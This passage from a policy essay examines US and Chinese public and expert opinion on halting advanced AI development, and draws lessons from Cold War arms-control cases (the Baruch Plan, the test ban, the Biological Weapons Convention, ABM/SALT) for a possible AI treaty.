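Several pollsters have asked Americans about China more directly. Change Research, a polling firm with mostly Democratic and progressive clients, asked voters a forced-choice question in April 2026. Its *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if America might lose its lead in AI. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that 65 percent of Americans surveyed by the AI Policy Institute, a US group that favors stronger regulation, wanted US companies to pace AI development even if China would not agree to a common speed.

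If that figure is accurate, most Americans reject the reason that Trump and Bessent give for carrying on. But "pace" is a mild word, and respondents can agree with it without committing to much. The institute's other headline figure is even harder to interpret, because the 83 percent who wanted to regulate *or* slow AI may include many who want only the mildest restraints.

Two other surveys found that Americans do care about leading in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that public opinion matches government policy on keeping an edge over China, at least for now. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), which surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026, found opinion more divided. Leading the world in AI was extremely or very important to 43 percent, somewhat important to 34 percent, and not too important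 or not at all important to 22 percent. Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to call it extremely or very important (54 against 34 percent), and people aged 65 and over were more than twice as likely to do so as those under 30.

These results are compatible with Change Research's, because a voter can want the United States to lead and still give up the lead for safety. RAND and Pew measured how much people value the lead, while Change Research measured whether they would trade it for safety. Change Research's results are closer to what a president would need to know before offering China a deal.

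What voters think they would be giving up also depends on which country they believe is ahead, and poll results on that question differ sharply. In Pew's survey, 36 percent of Americans said China was more advanced in developing AI, 12 percent said the United States was, 18 percent said the two were level, and a third were unsure. The British firm Public First found almost the reverse in 2026, with 51 percent of Americans naming their own country as the leader and 24 percent naming China, as Futurism reports. Pew let respondents choose a tie, but that alone can hardly explain the difference.

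If Pew is right, many Americans think China already leads in AI, contrary to most technical comparisons. That affects how to interpret their support for strict rules. A voter who thinks the United States is behind gives up nothing by saying she would accept losing the lead. She might support a lasting halt without fearing AI, as a country that is behind might. She might be less willing to stop if the government told her the United States was ahead.

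### Researchers trained in China and in the United States

AI researchers understand the technology, but few surveys of them separate China from the rest of Asia. The clearest and oldest comparison comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which asked researchers in 2016 when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median estimate was 28 years among researchers who took their first degree in China and 76 years among those who took it in the United States.

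This result would surprise anyone who assumes that people in China regard human-level AI as a fantasy. The whole field has since moved towards the Chinese estimate, which was 28 years from 2016, or 2044. In the latest round of the same series of surveys, from December 2024, the median date was 2042. But many of the researchers with Chinese degrees were working in other countries by 2016, so their answers may not reflect opinion inside China. The 2016 survey also came long before ChatGPT, when few researchers anywhere had reason to think hard about the date.

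The nearest comparison of researchers' views on catastrophe is by continent. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome was 10 percent among researchers who had graduated in Asia and 5 percent among those who had graduated in North America. Most people answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can double the median. "Asia" also includes India, Japan and South Korea. The figures are therefore weak evidence that Chinese researchers worry more than American ones, but they count against the idea that fear of AI is peculiar to Americans.

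By the end of 2024 the median for all researchers had risen to 10 percent, with an average of 18.3 percent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The question covered permanent and severe loss of human power as well as extinction, so supporters of a halt are slightly wrong when they say, as they often do, that experts put the risk of *extinction* at 10 percent. Only about a tenth of the nearly 20,000 people invited replied. People at frontier AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less at the conferences used to find participants.

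Interviews with researchers contrast with the 2016 figures. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that participants who knew Chinese research circles described widespread doubt there about an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself far beyond human ability. A professor from China said that people on Weibo, a Chinese social network, did not think it was possible, and that Chinese companies "just want to use AI to make some money."

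Both findings could be true. A researcher may expect machines to match people within a few decades but doubt that they would then far surpass people within months. That researcher would see less need for an emergency halt, because there would be time to notice and correct problems. These views would also fit the official Chinese documents. But the interviews record the impressions of a few people, and the incidents of 2026 may have changed some minds.

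More recent expert studies add little on China. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 specialists, of whom 91 said they were in North America and only 17 in Asia. It appears to be the study NDTV describes, in which experts saw a 10 percent chance of AI causing catastrophic harm within five years without further safeguards. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. A severe cyberattack could cause losses on that scale without threatening anyone's survival, so this figure is not comparable to the 10 percent for extinction.

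### What people think the other country would do

The argument for mutual restraint depends on how each side responds to the other, which ordinary polls don't measure. Lundgren and Tallberg did not tell their respondents what any other country was doing. American pollsters ask people to imagine falling behind China, which covers only one side's response.

In a better experiment, researchers would tell some respondents that the rival had stopped and that inspectors had confirmed it, others that the rival had promised to stop, and the rest that it was building as fast as it could. They would then ask all the respondents whether their own country should stop.

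If people think as players in an assurance game do, support for stopping at home should be much higher in the first group than in the last. If they fear only the rival's lead, they would see a confirmed halt by the rival as a chance to pull ahead, and support would stay low. A large gap between the first group and the second, which hears only a promise to halt, would mean that people want a deal but do not believe the other side. Inspections would then matter more than further warnings about AI. Researchers would have to run the experiment in both countries, and the Chinese half would face all the problems of sampling and candor.

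Pew and Public First asked Americans which country was ahead in AI, but not about China's intentions, such as whether it would keep an agreement. Public First polled 15 countries but not China, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China's AI models lead the global race but lack in trust*, so its results cover foreign views of the Chinese but not Chinese views of other countries.

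Trust in each government to regulate AI is a rough substitute for trust that it would honor a halt. AI News reports that in Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, a median of 37 percent trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 27 percent trusted China. China was not among the countries surveyed. Someone who doubts that Beijing would regulate AI well would probably also doubt that it would honor a halt, though inspections could ease only the second doubt.

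An older survey suggests that researchers and the public see the US–China rivalry differently. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), AI researchers rated the importance of reducing risks from US–China competition at 1.77 out of 3, the lowest of all the problems listed, while the American public rated it at 2.52. The question was about technology companies and governments managing the risk carefully, so some researchers may have given a low rating because they doubted that this could be done, not because they thought the competition harmless.

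### Whether opinion would move either government

American policy on AI has been more permissive than these polls suggest, and Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown even though most voters in Change Research's poll preferred strict rules to leading in AI. Few people vote mainly on AI, so a president can usually ignore public opinion about it. That could change if voters came to connect AI with something that affects them directly. Opposition to data centers has already created that connection to some extent, but a voter who objects to one near her house may be happy for a company to build it in another state.

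Americans who want restraint may also hesitate to rely on their government to impose it. According to AI News, only 31 percent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed, compared with an average of 54 percent. Low trust could weaken support for a treaty that officials would have to enforce, or strengthen support for outside inspectors.

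China's leaders do not have to win national elections, but they sometimes respond to public anger, as they did over air pollution in the 2010s. Fear of superintelligence has produced no comparable pressure. The Chinese public mostly likes AI products, which gives Xi little reason to slow AI development, but it would probably not punish him for signing a limit on systems that nobody uses yet.

Officials' own views matter more than either public's, but pollsters rarely reach them. In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners and policymakers. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, says the aim was to learn how they weigh risks, including loss of control, against the "strategic imperative" of deploying AI. That wording assumes deployment will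 go ahead and leaves only the precautions open. To test the argument for restraint, a survey would have to ask such people and their counterparts in Beijing whether they would support stopping, and under what conditions.

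## Past cases in which rivals were asked to give up a weapon or technology

Governments have faced a similar choice before, and declassified documents show what some of their leaders were thinking. In each of the four cases below, rival governments knew a technology was dangerous and had to respond to a proposal to limit it. One side was clearly behind in the first two cases.

### The Baruch Plan, 1946

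In June 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, probably fewer than a dozen. Bernard Baruch, its representative on the UN's atomic energy commission, offered to stop making bombs and dispose of the existing ones once a system of international control was working. Under his plan, an international agency would own or control every dangerous step in producing atomic energy, starting with the uranium mines, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator.

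The order of these steps was a problem for Moscow because the Soviet Union would have to open its territory to inspectors and give up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. The Americans would also always know how to make more. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed roughly the reverse. Every country would destroy its bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect and enforce the ban through its own laws. The United States would have disarmed before anyone could check what Soviet laboratories were doing.

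*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, a RAND study, concludes that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance, and that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's advantage. Another also attributes the plan's failure to growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics.

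When the Soviet Union refused, Stalin understood what the bomb could do, and he wanted it for that reason. He had set up a crash program to build one two weeks after Hiroshima, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

The episode is somewhat encouraging for supporters of a halt, because for a few years great powers seriously discussed ideas that would normally have seemed naive. A frightening AI incident might make such discussions possible again. But Baruch's plan failed less than a year and a half after Hiroshima, even though everyone had seen what the bomb could do.

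### China and the test ban

Mao Zedong decided to build nuclear weapons in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands in the Taiwan Strait. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) says he knew China could hardly neutralize American nuclear strength but thought even a few weapons would raise China's prestige. American officials understood that China also wanted to deter attack. A State Department study of October 1963, quoted by the National Security Archive, said a bomb would have "direct military value" to China for that purpose.

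In January 1963 President Kennedy told his National Security Council that the main purpose of the nuclear test ban talks with Moscow was "to halt or delay the development of an atomic capability by the Chinese Communists". Averell Harriman, one of his senior diplomats, suggested that the two superpowers could together force China to stop by threatening to destroy its facilities. The Joint Chiefs of Staff listed options ranging from propaganda to a nuclear strike, but warned that China might not keep to a ban it was forced to sign.

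Such talk went on at the highest level. According to Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014), the head of the Atomic Energy Commission wrote about an "accidental drop" on Chinese nuclear facilities in his diary entry on a White House meeting that June, and the State Department's published history omitted the passage. Kennedy also considered giving up a planned NATO nuclear force that Moscow disliked, partly to win Soviet cooperation against China.

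In July 1963 Kennedy asked Harriman, who was in Moscow to finish the treaty, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese nuclear program or accept American action against it. Khrushchev would not discuss it. He said that a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained", because whoever lacked the weapons "shouted the loudest". Burr and Richelson point out that Khrushchev could hardly plot against another communist country, so he may have been more worried than he admitted.

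The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each superpower could detect from outside the other's borders. A ban on underground tests would have been harder to check. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*, Khrushchev complained that Western governments had blocked earlier agreements by demanding "large-scale inspection of our territory". Both superpowers therefore kept their weapons and continued to improve them through underground tests.

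On the day of its first nuclear test, the Chinese government (1964) repeated its charge that the treaty was "a big fraud" that tried to "consolidate the nuclear monopoly". Kennedy had other reasons for wanting the treaty, including fear of radioactive fallout, but his words to the National Security Council show that Beijing was largely right about its purpose.

China also made a counteroffer on July 31, 1963, proposing that every country promise not to use, make, test or trade nuclear weapons, and that all existing ones be destroyed, according to the text in Peking Review (1963). China would have given up little, since it had no bombs, and the nuclear powers did not accept the offer. China later said that it would not have needed the bomb if they had, a claim that cannot be tested. In September 2026 Beijing again accused Washington of seeking a monopoly, this time in AI, but the reported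 statements included no comparable offer.

Lyndon Johnson's administration continued to consider attacking China's nuclear facilities. Robert Johnson, a State Department analyst, argued that a nuclear China would be less reckless than officials feared, that a strike might miss some facilities, and that China could rebuild the ones it lost. In September 1964 the president's advisers opposed an unprovoked American strike but were still interested in acting with Moscow, according to Burr and Richelson's *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (2001). Moscow did not respond, and China tested its bomb on October 16. Despite years of spy flights and satellite photographs, American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb and were surprised that it used enriched uranium.

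China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1992. The treaty recognizes any country that tested a bomb before 1967 as a nuclear power, so China could keep its weapons and did not have to accept the full inspections required of non-nuclear members. In 1996, after 45 tests, China stopped testing and signed the comprehensive test ban immediately after the United States, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry. Neither country has ratified it. China may have become more worried about the spread of nuclear weapons, and it wanted to repair its reputation after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. But it accepted these limits only after it had built its own arsenal.

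### The Biological Weapons Convention, 1972

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. He said these weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. His decision is the closest of these cases to the unilateral ban on uncontrollable AGI that Tegmark wants.

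Biological weapons were relatively easy for the United States to give up. They acted slowly and depended on the weather, and American leaders could rely on nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The United States also had reason to discourage a cheap weapon that poorer countries could copy. It destroyed its stockpile but continued research on defenses.

The Soviet Union had wanted a single treaty covering both biological and chemical weapons. It dropped this demand in 1971 and signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. The treaty bans developing, making and stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

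Within about two years Soviet leaders had greatly expanded their program, partly through Biopreparat, an organization that appeared to be civilian. The program eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat and built a large new anthrax plant in Kazakhstan. Western governments learned how big the program was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, acknowledged the program in 1992.

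Some supporters of a halt hope that a frightening accident will persuade governments to stop. But when an accident at Sverdlovsk killed Soviet citizens, the leadership hid it and continued the weapons program. The leak was local, and officials could believe that better filters and a more remote site would prevent another. An AI accident might have more effect if it exposed a danger that engineers could not fix and the government believed them.

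Nixon's decision to end the American biological weapons program also failed to reassure the people running the Soviet one. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans had a secret program too. The United States had in fact stopped, but it had no system of inspections that could have convinced them.

### Missile defense and strategic arms

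In the 1960s the Soviet Union began to build interceptors around Moscow to shoot down incoming missiles. By December 1965 the National Security Council's staff was summarizing the latest intelligence on Soviet missile defenses, according to State Department records. In June 1967, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that such defenses would only make each side build more missiles to overwhelm the other's. Kosygin objected that a defense saved lives and that offensive missiles were the real problem.

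In 1972 the Soviet Union accepted strict limits on missile defense. Some historians credit American scientists, who had explained the argument for limits to Soviet colleagues at private conferences. If they are right, this is the best example of persuasion working, and it supports the unofficial "Track 2" talks now under way on AI. But the United States had also started to build its own system, and Moscow may have agreed because it had reason to fear that the American one would be better. The two explanations are hard to separate, and both may be true.

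The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two defended sites each, with 100 interceptors per site. They reduced the limit to one site each in 1974. A second agreement, from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), froze the number of missile launchers. By then the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States and had more land-based missiles, so the freeze did not leave it behind. But the freeze did not limit warheads, and both countries went on fitting several to each missile.

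Each side checked the other by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide what they were meant to detect. This worked because missile silos and large radars are hard to conceal. In 1983 the United States spotted a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the ABM Treaty. Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 and later took the radar down. Later treaties, in 1987 and 1991, added inspections on the ground. The ABM Treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build defenses against countries such as North Korea.

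The same Soviet leaders signed the Biological Weapons Convention and the ABM Treaty less than seven weeks apart. They violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no verification measures, on an enormous scale, but mostly kept the ABM Treaty, where satellites could detect cheating. The ABM Treaty also spared Moscow an expensive arms race that it might have lost, so verification was not the only difference. Even so, the contrast suggests that supporters of a halt are right to insist on inspections.

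### Building first, restraint later

| Case | Who had the weapon | How others could check | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Only the United States | International ownership and inspection | The Soviet Union refused and built the bomb |
| Test ban of 1963 | Both superpowers, but not China | Detection from outside | The superpowers stopped the banned tests; China refused and built the bomb |
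| Biological Weapons Convention | Both superpowers had built them | No inspections | The United States stopped; the Soviet Union cheated |
| Missile defense and SALT | Both superpowers | Satellites | Both mostly kept to the limits |

In all four cases, leaders on both sides knew how destructive the weapons were before anyone asked them to accept limits. In the first two, this knowledge gave the country that was behind a reason to catch up. Missile defense is the only case in which a new understanding of a danger plausibly led both rivals to hold back. They came to understand that defenses would speed up the arms race, not that their own interceptors might harm them.

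In these cases, no country that was behind gave up a weapon its rival already had. The United States gave up biological weapons after building them, and had a more powerful weapon to fall back on. This is discouraging for anyone who wants both countries not to build superintelligence, because if the first one would be fatal, the two countries cannot wait to reach an agreement until each has its own. A limit on models only somewhat better than today's would be closer to SALT, because both countries already build similar systems, though China is still behind.

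Four cases are too few to establish a rule. These four may also give too pessimistic a picture, because rivals leave fewer documents about technologies they quietly decided not to build. Hatz cites historians of the Baruch Plan who similarly warn against relying on a single case and on a biased record.

### How AI differs

Most of the differences that critics stress between AI and these past cases make AI harder to limit. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Nobody lost a profitable product when governments gave up missile interceptors, but a halt to frontier AI would affect some of the world's most valuable companies. Biology is a closer match because the same skills and equipment are used for both medicine and weapons, which helped the Soviet Union hide its weapons program behind civilian work.

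AI is also hard to monitor. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that analysts cannot count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that their tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments could disagree about who is ahead. Among the works Hatz reviews, one argues that inspectors could make the problem manageable by checking chips instead of software, as nuclear inspectors track uranium. Another, which also favors controlling chips, warns that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and that nuclear technology has no real equivalent to releasing a trained model's weights. This evidence suggests that monitoring a few very large data centers would be more like watching missile silos, while finding secret research would be more like finding Biopreparat.

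Finally, no event has shown the dangers of AI as clearly as Hiroshima showed those of the bomb. The Hugging Face break-in was alarming, but it did not show what a superintelligence might do. Many of the works Hatz reviews note that governments today lack the broad agreement on AI's risks that they had on the bomb's after 1945.

Losing control of an AI would harm the country that built it too, which gives a leader who fears that outcome a reason to stop that Stalin and Mao never had with nuclear weapons. A nuclear bomb does not choose its own target, so a government that builds one mostly endangers other countries, at least until they retaliate. Biological weapons are the closest precedent, because an engineered germ could also spread back to the country that released it. That risk helped persuade Nixon to give up biological weapons, but Brezhnev continued the Soviet program despite it.

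The same difference gives each country an interest in the safety of the other's AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that no state gains if a rival loses control of superintelligence, so each has a reason to share methods of preventing that. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. But Jeffrey Ding found, in a study reported by Hatz, that sharing more complex safety technology takes close cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risks revealing secrets.

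The Chinese scholars Su and Jia see the nuclear comparison as a trap. Hatz defends it. He argues that a comparison can be useful even where two technologies differ, because it can show which policies are likely to fail and make radical ideas easier to discuss. This defense is convincing, but it supports using the history more as a warning than as a model.

### MIRI's comparison with wartime alliances

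Many parts of MIRI's draft agreement come from arms control. Gathering chips at known sites comes from the 1991 treaty on strategic arms, the monitoring of factories partly from the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, and short-notice inspections from the ban on chemical weapons. These precedents show that inspectors could do much of the verification, but not why governments would let them in.

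MIRI's governance team prefers to compare its proposed AI halt to alliances between enemies who faced a greater threat. Britain and the United States fought alongside the Soviet Union against Hitler, and China's Communists and Nationalists suspended their civil war to resist Japan. The team finds the comparison with nonproliferation incomplete, because nonproliferation keeps a weapon out of the wrong hands, while the halt would apply to everyone, including the superpowers. MIRI accepts that AI is not an external enemy in the same way and that the threat is not yet clear, but expects it to become clearer.

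These alliances are less encouraging than MIRI suggests, because they formed very late. Stalin made a pact with Hitler in 1939, and in 1941 he dismissed repeated warnings that Germany was about to invade, including one from Churchill, whom he suspected of trying to drag him into the war. He joined the coalition only after the invasion. The Chinese truce began only after Japan had occupied Manchuria for five years and two of the Nationalist leader's own generals had kidnapped him to force him to agree. Washington and Beijing might unite just as quickly after a first serious AI disaster if humanity could survive it, but MIRI fears a disaster that would kill everyone.

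A commenter on MIRI's essay suggests a more modest deal, in which the United States and China could keep everyone else from getting AGI, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons, even if neither believed that AGI would be hard to control. This has a much better precedent in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). According to the RAND study that Hatz cites, the NPT became possible once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from limiting everyone else. But the NPT let the superpowers keep their nuclear weapons, and a similar deal on AI would let both countries continue to build it.
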